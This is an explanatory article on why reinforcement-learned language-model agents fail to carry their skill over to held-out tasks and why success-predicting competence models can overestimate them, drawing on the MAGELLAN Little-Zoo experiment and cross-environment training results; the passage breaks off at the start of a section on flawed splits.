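# Why language-model agents may not carry their competence over to held-out tasks, and how to diagnose the gap

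## What competence, held-out tasks and competence models are

A language-model agent is a large language model that works through a task by acting, one step at a time, in an environment that responds to its actions. Developers train such agents partly by having them attempt many tasks and reinforcing the behaviour that leads to success. An agent trained this way can be nearly perfect on the tasks it practised and much weaker on tasks that look closely related. Some developers also train a second model solely to predict how often the agent will succeed at a given task, and that model can fail to predict the drop in performance. The agent's weakness and the wrong prediction are separate failures, and we need a few exact definitions to tell them apart.

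### Agents, environments, goals and episodes

Unlike a chatbot, an agent works in a loop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a model that plans, acts, looks at the result and adjusts its plan, repeating these steps until it finishes or needs a person's input. For example, a model filing receipts from a business trip reads each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, and submits the claim. If the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent has to find out what the cap is before it tries again, even though nobody scripted that step. Anthropic lists four components of an agent, which are the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails it runs under), its tools and its environment. Changing any one of them can change how often the agent succeeds, so a success rate describes the whole combination.

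The environment is whatever receives the agent's actions and returns observations. For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed people who build training environments. Their examples include a code repository with a failing test, an imitation of the Airbnb website, and a working copy of a spreadsheet program. A grader, usually automatic, decides whether an attempt succeeded, for instance by running the test again. Barber and Denain also warn that people in the trade use terms loosely. Some use "environment" for a single container holding one task, others for a collection of containers holding many.

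Here, a goal is an instruction together with a starting situation. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) give this definition in *MAGELLAN*, where they trained an agent in a small text game called Little-Zoo. One of their goals shows why the definition includes the starting situation. The instruction is to grow a lion, and the scene contains water, a carrot seed, a baby cow and a baby lion. The agent must water the seed, give the grown plant to the cow and give the grown cow to the lion. If the scene had no water, the instruction would be the same, but no sequence of actions could carry it out.

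An episode is one attempt at a goal, from the starting situation to success, failure or the step limit. *AgentJet* (2026), which describes a system for training agents, uses "turn" for a single request to the model and its reply, and one episode may contain many turns before any reward arrives. The experimenter chooses the step limit. Gaven and colleagues set it at one and a half times the length of the shortest solution, so a goal involving a lion that takes at least 10 actions has a limit of 15.

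### How reinforcement learning changes an agent

A language model's weights are the millions or billions of numbers that determine how probable each next action is. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a goal, usually several times, and the grader scores each attempt. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actions in successful attempts more probable. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used eight attempts per task. If three succeed, the algorithm can make their actions more probable relative to those in the other five. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, a model trained with GRPO, a widely used algorithm, learns nothing from that goal, because GRPO compares attempts with one another.

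*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, contrasts training agents with the older practice of training chatbots on human preferences, where an episode is one prompt and one reply. An agent's reward may depend on a long chain of actions, only some of them useful.

The agent uses the same weights for every goal, so training on one goal also changes its behaviour on others. Gaven and colleagues call this competence transfer, and it is why a trained agent can succeed at goals it never practised. But the agent is scored only on its training goals, so success on other goals is a by-product. Whether it succeeds on them depends on what it learned, which could be, for example, the general rule that animals need feeding or a habit tied to the scenes it saw in training.

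### Competence and the generalisation gap

The agent's competence on a goal g, written C(g), is the probability that the agent in its present state reaches g within the step limit. Even in a game like Little-Zoo, where the same action always has the same effect, the outcome can vary because the agent draws its actions at random from the probabilities its weights produce. Each training update changes the agent slightly, and C(g) changes with it. A higher step limit can also raise C(g) without any change in the agent.

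Experimenters estimate C(g) from the success rate over repeated episodes, because they can't observe it directly. If an agent succeeds in 14 of 20 episodes, the estimate is 70%. The estimate approaches C(g) as the number of episodes grows.

Practised goals are the ones the agent met in training. Held-out goals are ones the experimenter kept out of training and uses only for testing. The generalisation gap is the success rate on practised goals minus the success rate on held-out goals. This is a special case of the definition that Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give for rewards of any kind in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They warn that an agent that acts at random will probably have a gap of about zero, since it does equally badly on both sets of goals. They also warn that the held-out goals may be harder or easier than the practised ones, in which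 case part of the gap has nothing to do with generalisation. They advise always reporting the gap together with the success rate on held-out goals.

An agent's gains in its training environment can be much larger than its gains in other environments. Xi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and its success rate on ALFWorld test tasks rose from 13% to 92%. Its average score in four other environments, including web shopping and a crafting game, rose by about 5 points. The 7-billion-parameter version gained 65 points on ALFWorld and an average of 3 points in the other four. Measuring gains over the untrained model partly accounts for differences in difficulty between environments. These environments did differ in difficulty, since the smaller model scored 62 in one of the five and 13 in another before training.

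A new environment is a big jump, though, because it brings new actions and new kinds of observation. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) reports a test with a smaller change, in which the agent trained on four types of ALFWorld chore and then tried two new types, cooling an object and fetching two objects. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it scored 58% and 36% on these, compared with 43% and 21% for prompting without training. Training on the four types therefore helped with the new ones, but the agent was still far from mastering them. The Qwen2.5 models are small by 2026 standards, and their figures don't show how large the gap is in a frontier agent.

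An average success rate also hides how success is distributed across goals. A category is a set of goals of one type, such as "grow a carnivore". Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of episodes across ten goals in one category. It might have a 60% chance on each goal, or it might always reach six of them and never the other four. The second pattern is partial mastery, which means reliable success on some goals in a category and failure on others. Giving the agent a second attempt at each goal distinguishes the two cases. With a 60% chance on each goal, the share of goals reached rises to 84% on average, while under partial mastery it stays at 60% however often the agent tries. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, similarly criticize coding benchmarks because a single pass rate conceals which tasks an agent fails and why.

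### Competence models and their uses

A competence model takes a goal g and returns c(g), a prediction of C(g) between 0 and 1. It learns from records of past episodes, each consisting of a goal and its outcome. The competence model in *MAGELLAN* is itself a language model, which Gaven and colleagues trained on the agent's 5,000 most recent episodes. Because it reads the text of the goal, it can return a prediction for a goal that nobody has tried.

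Other researchers call such a predictor an assessor. *PredictaBoard* (2025) defines an assessor as a function from a task instance to a probability of success, and *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) defines it as an external system that predicts another system's scores. The competence model in *MAGELLAN* differs slightly from the original idea, which *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes as a predictor that learns from results on test data, which the system under study did not train on. *MAGELLAN*'s model learns from practice, so its training data includes no examples of the agent failing on a held-out goal, which is what it would need to predict.

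A competence model can help choose what an agent should practise next. Goals that the agent always or never reaches teach it little. Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned wanting a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, and one suggested that a task might be dropped once the rate nears 70%. Measuring these rates directly requires running episodes, whereas a competence model can predict them with almost none. Gaven and colleagues used their model to steer practice towards goals with the most learning progress, meaning those where predicted competence was changing fastest.

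Another is deciding whether to give the agent a task at all. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered language models a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model could solve half of its contracts, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The models predicted their own success, and all of them, including GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were overconfident. Their choices were roughly rational given their estimates, but they lost money because the estimates were too high. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) extends the finding of overconfidence to agents on multi-step tasks.

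The remaining use is forecasting results for tasks and agents that nobody has yet tested together. Ge and colleagues put the average cost of running one agent through SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repair tasks, at $350 to $500. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) estimates that measuring the difficulty of 100 tasks with ten runs each would take about 100 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while predicting it from task descriptions would take about 4 million.

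None of these uses requires knowing how a particular episode will turn out, which a competence model cannot determine. If C(g) is 0.6, then 0.6 is the best possible prediction, and four episodes in ten will still fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) makes the related point that a predictor can rank failures above successes across a whole benchmark and still be unable to distinguish good runs from bad runs of the same task.

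### Two failures with similar numbers

If an agent succeeds in 95% of episodes on practised goals and 60% on held-out goals, its generalisation gap is 35 points. If its competence model predicted 90% for the held-out goals, the competence model's error is 90 minus 60, or 30 points.

The agent's gap and the competence model's error are different problems, even though the two numbers are close and both are calculated from the same 60% success rate on held-out goals. If the competence model had predicted 60%, its error would have been zero, but the agent's gap would still have been 35 points. If the agent had reached 95% on held-out goals and the model had predicted 65%, there would have been no gap, but the model would have underestimated the agent by 30 points.

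They also cause different kinds of harm. Suppose each success on a held-out goal earns $1 and each failure costs $2. At the predicted success rate of 90%, a task is worth 70 cents on average, so the developer gives it to the agent. At the true rate of 60%, it loses 20 cents on average. A competence model that predicted 60% would not have made the agent any better, but the developer would have known not to give it the task.

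An agent's poor generalisation can only partly explain why a competence model overestimates it, because a competence model that had learned where the agent generalises badly would have predicted the lower success rate. Gaven and colleagues found that their competence model overestimated the agent on unseen goals of the hardest category, and they attribute the error to the agent's imperfect generalisation, which leaves part of the error unexplained. The 30 points in the invented case could also have more than one source. For example, the competence model may have learned from an earlier version of the agent.

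To diagnose the gap, the investigator first chooses which goals to hold out, since that choice determines what a gap can mean, and measures the agent on each one. The investigator then picks a competence model and scores its predictions against those measurements. The predictions and measurements can then be used to separate the competence model's error from the agent's own failure to generalise. Only after that is it worth changing the tasks, and then the training, to find out what caused the failure.

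## The Little-Zoo experiment and its unexplained error

Gaven and colleagues built MAGELLAN to let an agent choose its own practice goals from a very large set, not to study failures of generalisation. The method needed an efficient way to estimate the agent's current competence at each goal. When they tested this competence model on goals the agent had never practised, its predictions were close in three categories and far off in the fourth. *Grounding LLMs as Autotelic Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Romac, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the team, describes the experiment again and adds some tests.

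### A game about feeding animals

Little-Zoo presents everything as text. At each step the agent reads which objects are in the scene, what it is carrying and which object it is standing on. It then picks one of eight actions, which include going to an object, grasping it and releasing it. The objects are furniture, plants, herbivores and carnivores, but the text doesn't include these category names. The agent must already know, or find out, that a deer eats plants and a lion does not.

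Grasping an object takes at least two actions, one to reach it and one to pick it up. Growing a plant takes four, because the agent has to fetch water and bring it to the seed. Each animal in the chain adds three more: picking up what has just grown, going to the baby animal and releasing the food. Growing a herbivore therefore takes seven actions, and growing a carnivore takes ten.

Most goals in the game are impossible because any instruction can be paired with any scene, and most scenes lack something the instruction needs, such as water. The text doesn't mark these goals as impossible, so failing at one looks the same to the agent as failing at a goal that is merely hard.

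The full game has about 20 million goals. The main experiment used 25,000 of them for training, in the same proportions.

| Category | Shortest solution (actions) | Step limit | Share of goals | Goals in a set of 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | none | – | 80% | about 20,000 |
| Grasp an object | 2 | 3 | 16% | about 4,000 |
| Grow a plant | 4 | 6 | 3.2% | about 800 |
| Grow a herbivore | 7 | 11 | 0.7% | about 175 |
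| Grow a carnivore | 10 | 15 | 0.1% | about 25 to 32 |

The last column is the share multiplied by 25,000. Rounding matters for carnivores because a share of exactly 0.1% gives 25 goals, while 0.13% would give about 32. Either way, the agent has very few carnivore goals to learn from. These are also the longest goals, so it is hard to tell whether rarity or length causes the failures. An agent that chose its goals uniformly at random for 500,000 episodes would attempt each goal about 20 times. About 400,000 of those episodes would go to impossible goals and about 500 to carnivore goals.

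### Learning progress and how MAGELLAN estimates it

To avoid that waste, MAGELLAN chooses which goals to practice by learning progress, which is zero both for goals the agent always reaches and for goals it can never reach. If C<sub>t</sub>(g) is the agent's competence on goal g after t episodes, its learning progress over the next k episodes is C<sub>t+k</sub>(g) − C<sub>t</sub>(g). Nobody can measure that in advance, so most methods use the recent change, C<sub>t</sub>(g) − C<sub>t−k</sub>(g), on the assumption that the agent will keep improving on goals where it has just improved.

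MAGELLAN gets both terms from its competence model, which starts from the same pretrained language model as the agent. The competence model converts the text of a goal into an embedding, a long list of numbers. A small neural network then uses the embedding to predict the probability of success.

The model learns from the outcomes of the agent's recent episodes, each recorded as 1 for success or 0 for failure. Training reduces cross-entropy loss. For a prediction c, the loss is −ln c if the agent succeeded and −ln(1 − c) if it failed. A prediction of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 after a success and 2.30 after a failure. If the agent succeeds in seven episodes out of ten, the prediction with the lowest average loss is 0.7, so training pushes predictions towards the success rate.

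Each training step adjusts both the language model and the small network. Predictions for goals with similar embeddings tend to rise and fall together, so when the agent starts succeeding at growing one deer, the predictions for other deer goals rise too, including goals it has never tried. This can make predictions on held-out goals wrong, because success on practised carnivore goals can raise the predictions for unseen ones whether or not the agent can reach them.

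MAGELLAN also stores older copies of the competence model's weights. To estimate learning progress on a goal, it runs the current copy and an old copy on the same text and takes the absolute difference between their predictions. A rise from 0.2 to 0.5 and a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 both give 0.3, so the agent returns to goals it is forgetting.

The agent then picks its next goal with probability proportional to estimated learning progress, except in a share of episodes where it picks uniformly at random from all goals. That share falls from 100% at the start of training to 20%. Four out of five random picks are impossible goals, so even late in training the agent spends at least 16% of its episodes on goals it cannot reach.

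Two design choices mattered in ablations, which change one part of a method at a time. When the researchers froze the language model and trained only the small network, the estimates were poor, evidently because pretraining alone had not arranged the goals in a way that was useful for predicting success. Training was also more stable when the agent and the competence model had separate adapters (small sets of added weights that are trained while the original weights stay fixed) than when they shared one set.

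### Rival estimators

The simplest alternative keeps a separate record of recent outcomes for each goal and estimates learning progress by comparing the newer half of the record with the older half. This takes little computation, but success at growing one deer has no effect on the estimate for growing another, and a goal with no record gets a default estimate of zero.

A second approach pools the records by category. Every outcome on a carnivore goal then updates the estimate for all carnivore goals, which makes the estimate far less noisy. But a person has to sort the goals into groups beforehand, and in Little-Zoo that person also has to know which goals are impossible. Romac explains that if the group for growing carnivores included all the scenes where it can't be done, the group's success rate would stay near zero even after the agent had learned every possible goal, and the estimator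 would detect no progress. The researchers therefore placed only possible goals in the four categories and put the impossible ones in a fifth group. MAGELLAN has to learn its grouping by itself, while this estimator relies on groups made by experts.

Experimenters can also pause training at intervals and test the agent directly. This gives the best estimates but takes the most compute. To get a reference for a first comparison, the team tested an agent on 2,048 episodes per group after every 1,000 training episodes. Over 50,000 training episodes, that took about 100,000 test episodes per group. Testing each of the 25,000 goals even once at every interval would have taken well over a million test episodes.

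MAGELLAN's error against this reference was similar to that of the methods with expert groups, and MAGELLAN used no test episodes. The team repeated the comparison with 50,000 and 100,000 goals. Romac also reports a check on mathematics problems, using a simulated learner that picked up algebra, then geometry, then number theory. MAGELLAN followed the rise in each subject closely, while the per-goal records did not. A simulated learner's competence is known on every problem, so the estimates can be checked directly, but this test can't show whether MAGELLAN detects where a real agent fails to generalise.

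### What the agents learned

The agent in the main experiment was Flan-T5, a language model with 248 million parameters. It trained for 500,000 episodes with an algorithm that stores past steps and reuses them for several updates. The researchers repeated each run with 8 random seeds. Every 5,000 episodes, they measured the success rate on 64 practised goals from each category. There were only 25 to 32 practised carnivore goals, so the carnivore sample must have contained repeats.

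Agents that chose goals with MAGELLAN reached a success rate of at least 90% in all four categories. No other method did this without expert groups, and agents that relied on per-goal records never learned to grow carnivores. Agents using expert groups learned fastest, which Romac attributes to the random draws. With expert groups, the agent draws a group first and then a goal within it, so one random draw in five goes to carnivores, compared with about one in a thousand under MAGELLAN.

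### The errors on held-out goals

The researchers then tested the agents on held-out goals and compared each agent's success rate with its estimator's prediction. The table gives the average difference.

| Category | MAGELLAN | Expert groups | Per-goal records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
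| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

Per-goal records contain nothing about a held-out goal, so the prediction defaults to zero and the error equals the agent's own success rate. Averaged over training, agents trained with these records succeeded on 98% of unseen grasping goals, 78% of unseen plant goals and 34% of unseen herbivore goals. They never learned to grow carnivores, so the default prediction of zero was exactly right there and produced the only perfect score in the table, despite using no information about those goals.

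The 0.00 also shows that the columns describe different agents. Each estimator chose the practice goals for its own set of agents and was then scored on those agents. An estimator can therefore score better simply because its agents are easier to predict, and agents that always fail are very easy to predict.

MAGELLAN and the expert groups both predicted held-out success almost perfectly for grasping, but their errors grew with each harder category. For carnivores, MAGELLAN overestimated the agents' success by 30 percentage points and the expert groups by 28. This two-point difference is small compared with the variation across seeds, which had a standard deviation of 16 points for MAGELLAN and 8 for the expert groups.

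The figures are averages over all of training, so they probably understate how wrong the predictions were once the agents had learned to grow carnivores. Before that, the agents failed and the estimators had only failures to learn from, so the error should have been close to zero. If it stayed at zero for the first 150,000 of the 500,000 episodes, an overall average of 0.30 would require an average of 0.43 over the rest.

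Gaven and colleagues attribute the error to the agents' imperfect generalisation, which would produce it when the estimator uses expert groups. The estimator's prediction for an unseen carnivore goal is the agent's recent success rate on practised carnivore goals. Because it cannot represent a difference between practised and unseen goals in the same group, the whole generalisation gap becomes prediction error, even though the records are accurate.

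MAGELLAN can give each carnivore goal its own prediction because its input includes the whole scene, so in principle it could have learned which ones the agent would fail. In practice it did no better than a single average for the category, possibly because it learned only from practised goals. The nearly equal errors fit the researchers' explanation but don't establish how much of the 0.30 it accounts for.

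### Carnivore goals among the impossible ones

The team plotted the competence model's embeddings of practised and held-out goals from one training run in two dimensions, using a technique designed to keep similar items close together. Before training, the goals formed no recognisable groups. After training, they were grouped by category, with held-out goals among the practised goals of the same category. Impossible goals formed separate clusters according to what made them impossible. The model had apparently learned something about the rules of the game just by predicting success and failure.

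The model placed a few carnivore goals among the impossible ones. Romac suggests that the agent had not completely mastered the category, which would be partial mastery as defined earlier. If the agent keeps failing on a particular carnivore goal, that goal's record looks like an impossible goal's, so it is reasonable for the model to classify it as one.

These goals cannot explain the overestimate, because the model's predictions are low in that region of the plot. They do suggest that the average of 0.30 mixes goals for which its predictions were too high with others for which they were about right or too low. The plot also comes from a single run, and two-dimensional plots of this kind can distort distances.

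A goal in the wrong cluster can stay there for a long time. If both the old and the current copy of the model predict failure on it, its estimated learning progress is zero, and the agent returns to it only when it is drawn at random.

### Replacing every goal during training

Real collections of tasks change over time, and the team tested the effect of such a change by replacing all the goals at once. They trained one agent with MAGELLAN and paused it every 50,000 episodes. At each pause, they swapped the practised goals for held-out ones and trained copies of the agent for another 50,000 episodes. Each copy chose its goals by one of four methods: MAGELLAN, expert groups, per-goal records or uniform random choice. They ran each method with 8 seeds. All the copies at a given pause started from the same agent, so this comparison avoids the main weakness of the one in the table of errors.

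The outcome depended on when the exchange took place. When it came after 150,000 episodes, the agent was partway through learning to grow carnivores. MAGELLAN treated the new carnivore goals as similar to the old ones, so the agent kept practising them and learned about as fast as with expert groups and faster than with the other methods. When the exchange came after 50,000 episodes, the agent had mastered grasping and plants and was making no measurable progress on anything else. All the estimates of learning progress were therefore zero and could not guide the choice of goals. Agents with expert groups found the next learnable goals sooner, again because they rarely drew impossible goals at random.

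This test measures how useful the predictions are for choosing what to practise. It does not measure their accuracy on goals that remain unpractised, because the agents start practising the new goals immediately. A competence model could overestimate the agent's competence by 30 points on every new carnivore goal and still direct the agent to the right category.

*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) gives a general explanation of the difficulty at 50,000 episodes. Past learning progress can't rank goals on which the agent has made no progress yet, even if some are within reach and others are not. It also doesn't count benefits to other goals. In Little-Zoo, for example, learning to grow plants makes herbivores learnable, but the estimate for a plant goal reflects only progress on that goal.

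Pappalardo and colleagues' remedy is to ask a language model, before training starts, which tasks are likely to help with which others and which are feasible at a given stage. They combined these judgments with measured learning progress and tested the combination on 256 text goals in the crafting game Craftax. The gains were largest when training aimed at a single goal, including some goals on which agents guided by learning progress alone had made almost no headway. The method changes how an agent picks its practice tasks, which might give it more experience of rare categories, but it doesn't address predictions for held-out goals.

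### Small scale and later work

Gaven and colleagues acknowledge that they worked at a small scale. Their agent is tiny by 2026 standards, and Little-Zoo is an orderly, predictable world. The 30-point error found there therefore can't be used to estimate how wrong a frontier agent's competence model would be.

The team has since reused the competence model for other purposes. Romac's thesis describes a version that predicts how well a language model and several possible helpers, such as calculators, would each do on a question and what each would cost, then chooses whether to ask for help. On mathematics problems, it did as well as or better than a running average for each problem type, even though only the running average used the problem types. The predictor has a fixed target here because the language model and helpers do not change, whereas the agent in Little-Zoo keeps changing as it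 trains.

*HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger model and a richer game, a version of Crafter in which a player gathers wood and stone and builds tools from them. Mistral 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, plans by calling on skills that a small network carries out. MAGELLAN picks the goals to practise, and a similar competence model predicts which skills the small network can perform from its current position. A skill with a low prediction still has a minimum chance of being offered to the planner. Carta and colleagues point out that otherwise the agent would never practise the skills it was bad at, and neither the skill nor the prediction could improve.

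One of the comparisons on unseen goals comes close to a pure test of generalisation. Making a wooden sword requires the same preparation as making a wooden pickaxe, and only the last action differs. The agents practised making the pickaxe but never the sword. HERAKLES made the pickaxe in 47% of attempts and the sword in 40%, though both figures varied widely across the five seeds. A simpler agent, in which the language model chose every elementary action itself, made the pickaxe in 75% of attempts and the sword in 0%.

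Other changes lowered HERAKLES's performance more. Its overall score in the game fell from 39.1 to 32.8 when the researchers reworded its goals with synonyms, and to 19.2 when they required each collecting or crafting goal to be achieved four times in a row. The repetition made almost no difference to collecting wood, with 92% success for one piece and 91% for four, so the drop must come from other goals. These results show a generalisation gap in a 7-billion-parameter agent, but they don't show whether a competence model would have predicted it, because they measure only the agents' performance.

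## Choosing which tasks to hold out

HERAKLES did almost as well on an item it had never practised as on a similar practised one, but much worse when it had to repeat its goals. A generalisation gap therefore applies only to the kind of goal that was held out, so an investigator needs to choose that kind deliberately.

### From new instances to new environments

Held-out goals can resemble the practised ones closely or hardly at all. The table lists four common choices, from nearest to farthest.

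| Held-out goals | Example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| New instances of a practised type | Growing a lion in a new scene | Did the agent learn the type of task, or only the instances it met? |
| Harder instances | Shopping requests that the untrained model usually fails | Does skill gained on easy tasks carry over to hard ones? |
| New combinations or longer tasks | Making a sword after practising only the pickaxe | Can the agent rearrange steps it already knows? |
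| New environments | Household chores after training on web shopping | Does the agent's skill survive a change of actions and observations? |

Gaven and colleagues chose the held-out tasks closest to training. Their held-out goals in Little-Zoo came from the same categories as the practised ones. An agent that had only memorised its training goals would still fail on them. Earlier research suggests that this is a real risk. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises that research, reporting that agents trained by reinforcement learning often do poorly on new levels of a game, or when its layout or physics changes slightly. Researchers responded with benchmarks such as CoinRun, a platform game with program-generated levels, so that they could train agents on some levels and test them on others.

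Harder goals would lower the success rate even of an agent that had practised them. An experimenter can find out how much the lack of practice matters by training a second agent on the hard goals and comparing the two agents' success rates on them.

Some held-out tasks combine familiar steps in new ways. Failure on these tasks suggests that the agent learned whole sequences rather than steps it can reuse. But longer tasks also fail more often, even if the agent generalises perfectly. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 77% of five-step tasks but only 46% of fifteen-step tasks.

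A new environment changes the actions, observations and responses to mistakes at once, and any of these changes could make the agent fail. Appearance is also a poor guide to how different two environments are. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, helped agents in a simulated science laboratory more than training on the more realistic ALFWorld did.

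If an agent will only ever work on one shopping site, new instances of the task types it practised are the right test. For diagnosis, several held-out sets at increasing distances from the training tasks are more informative than one. If an agent fails on new instances of a practised type, a new environment didn't cause the failure. If it handles new instances, harder ones and new combinations but fails in a new environment, the cause is probably something that only the new environment changed.

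### Easy and hard tasks in one environment

Xi and colleagues tested two of these choices, harder instances and new environments. Besides ALFWorld, they used WebShop, where the agent searches for and buys products; SearchQA, where it answers questions with a search engine; TextCraft, where it crafts Minecraft items; and BabyAI, a grid world where it moves and handles objects. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters and averaged each agent's results over eight attempts per test task. WebShop and BabyAI give partial credit, so their scores are average rewards rather than success rates.

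The untrained 7-billion-parameter model attempted each task eight times, and its average result determined whether the task was labelled easy or hard. Separate agents were then trained on the easy tasks, the hard tasks and all the tasks. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on test tasks it had not trained on.

| Environment | Trained on easy, tested on easy | Trained on easy, tested on hard | Trained on hard, tested on hard | Untrained, tested on hard |
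|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 88.1 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 17.4 |
| SearchQA | 85.8 | 21.1 | 27.0 | 10.4 |
| TextCraft | 98.2 | 47.4 | 57.3 | 16.0 |
| ALFWorld | 95.2 | 89.7 | 94.6 | 21.4 |
| BabyAI | 95.2 | 76.1 | 77.9 | 47.9 |

Training on easy WebShop tasks raised the agent's score on hard ones by 60.1 points, from 17.4 to 77.5. Training on the hard tasks themselves raised it by 64.0 points, only 3.9 more.

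Measuring a failure to generalise requires a second agent that practised the held-out tasks, because those tasks may also be harder. In TextCraft, the agent that practised easy tasks scored 98.2 on those and 47.4 on hard ones, a difference of 51 points. The agent that practised hard tasks scored only 57.3 on them, so lack of practice accounts for about 10 of the 51 points, and the rest reflects how hard the tasks are. In SearchQA, lack of practice accounts for about 6 points out of 65.

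Skill also carried over from hard tasks to easy ones. In three of the five environments, agents trained only on hard tasks did better on easy tasks than agents that had practised the easy ones, and in the other two they came within 3 points.

Competence can also be uneven when training covers every difficulty level. After training on all the TextCraft tasks, the 7-billion-parameter agent scored 95.2 on easy test tasks and 52.3 on hard ones. With 57 easy and 43 hard tasks, these scores average 76.8, but Xi and colleagues report 80.9 for the whole set. (Their figures for ALFWorld and BabyAI after training on all tasks have similar mismatches.) If the error is in the score for hard tasks, the correct value is about 62, which is still 33 points below the score for easy ones.

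Either way, the agent was far from mastering the hard tasks, though averages alone can't show whether it had mastered some of them or had a middling chance on each. Practising the easy tasks first and then the hard ones raised its score on hard tasks to 64.0, so this model could do better than the lower score.

Sorting tasks by difficulty can mislead when it relies on eight attempts per task, because eight attempts give a noisy estimate. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success on every task in a large set. Luck alone will make some tasks look easier than others. If an experimenter calls the better half easy and the worse half hard, the model will appear to succeed in 64% of attempts at the easy tasks and 36% of attempts at the hard ones. Eight new attempts at each task would show a success rate of about 50% for both groups.

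Sorting tasks by one model's results therefore exaggerates the difference between that model's scores on easy and hard tasks. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 44.1 on easy WebShop tasks and 17.4 on hard ones. If those scores come from the attempts Xi and colleagues used for sorting, 17.4 is too low and the gain of 60.1 points is too large. But the model averaged 28.6 over all WebShop tasks, and its true average on the harder half should be no higher than that, so the gain should still be at least about 49 points. The trained agents' scores come from new attempts and don't have this bias.

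### Results in new environments

Xi and colleagues next trained each model in one environment and tested it in all five. The table shows how this training changed the 7-billion-parameter model's scores.

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
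| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |
| *Score before training* | *28.6* | *31.2* | *33.6* | *26.6* | *67.0* |

On average, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 41 points in the environment it trained on and 3.4 points in the others. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 51 points in its training environment and 3.3 in the others. In WebShop, 7-billion-parameter agents trained in other environments averaged 32 points, compared with 86.5 for the agent trained there. This 54-point gap is far larger than the 4 points an agent lost on hard WebShop tasks by training only on easy ones.

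The average gain was small, but the results varied widely. Of the 40 combinations of model, training environment and new environment, 28 showed a gain and 12 a loss. The version of the study at the machine-learning conference ICML, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, therefore calls the transfer "unstable", where the earlier version called it "weaker".

The 7-billion-parameter agent trained on BabyAI had the largest loss, falling from 28.59 to 10.25 on WebShop. This drop made its average change in new environments negative, at −3.2 points, even though it gained an average of 1.8 points across the other three. Xi and colleagues suspect that the agent had come to depend on the list of valid actions that BabyAI prints at every step. Experimenters can test this explanation by changing the task.

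The largest gain, 18.5 points, was on WebShop after training on SearchQA. Both environments require searching. The untrained model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search box, whereas the trained agent searched for the key details.

An agent's gain also depended on the environment it moved to. Training in other environments usually helped in TextCraft and BabyAI, but on average it made almost no difference in SearchQA and slightly lowered performance in ALFWorld. Xi and colleagues attribute this to strict checking of actions and sparse feedback, such as ALFWorld returning "Nothing happens" for every invalid action. That can't be the whole explanation, because they classify TextCraft as strict too, and it also rewards only complete success.

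Another language model, GPT-5-mini, sorted the failures into eight types. In WebShop, "state or memory inconsistency", which includes forgetting earlier results and repeating finished steps, made up 4.3% of failures for agents trained there and 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere. In SearchQA, guessing or inventing an answer made up a similar share of failures in the two groups, 23.8% and 21.2%. A new environment can therefore lead to a different kind of failure, as in WebShop, or to more failures of the same kind, as in SearchQA.

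In another experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model was trained in one environment until it stopped improving and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs of environments. It mostly kept what it had learned in the first environment, where the largest loss was 9 points, on TextCraft after training on SearchQA. In the second environment, 5 of the 20 agents scored higher than an agent trained only there, and 12 of the other 15 fell short by less than 5 points. In most cases, then, the model could learn the second environment with practice, so its low scores without practice were not due to a fixed limit.

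Training in two environments did not guarantee good performance in the other three. The agent trained on TextCraft scored 38 on WebShop, but 23 after further training on BabyAI. The order of training also affected scores. An agent trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 41 on TextCraft, while one trained in the reverse order scored 25.

All these results come from small models of one family, trained with one algorithm, GRPO. The apparent loss can range from a few points to more than 50, depending on which tasks are held out.

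### How a split goes wrong

The measured success rate can be too high for reasons unrelated to generalisation, whichever kind of goal an experimenter holds out.

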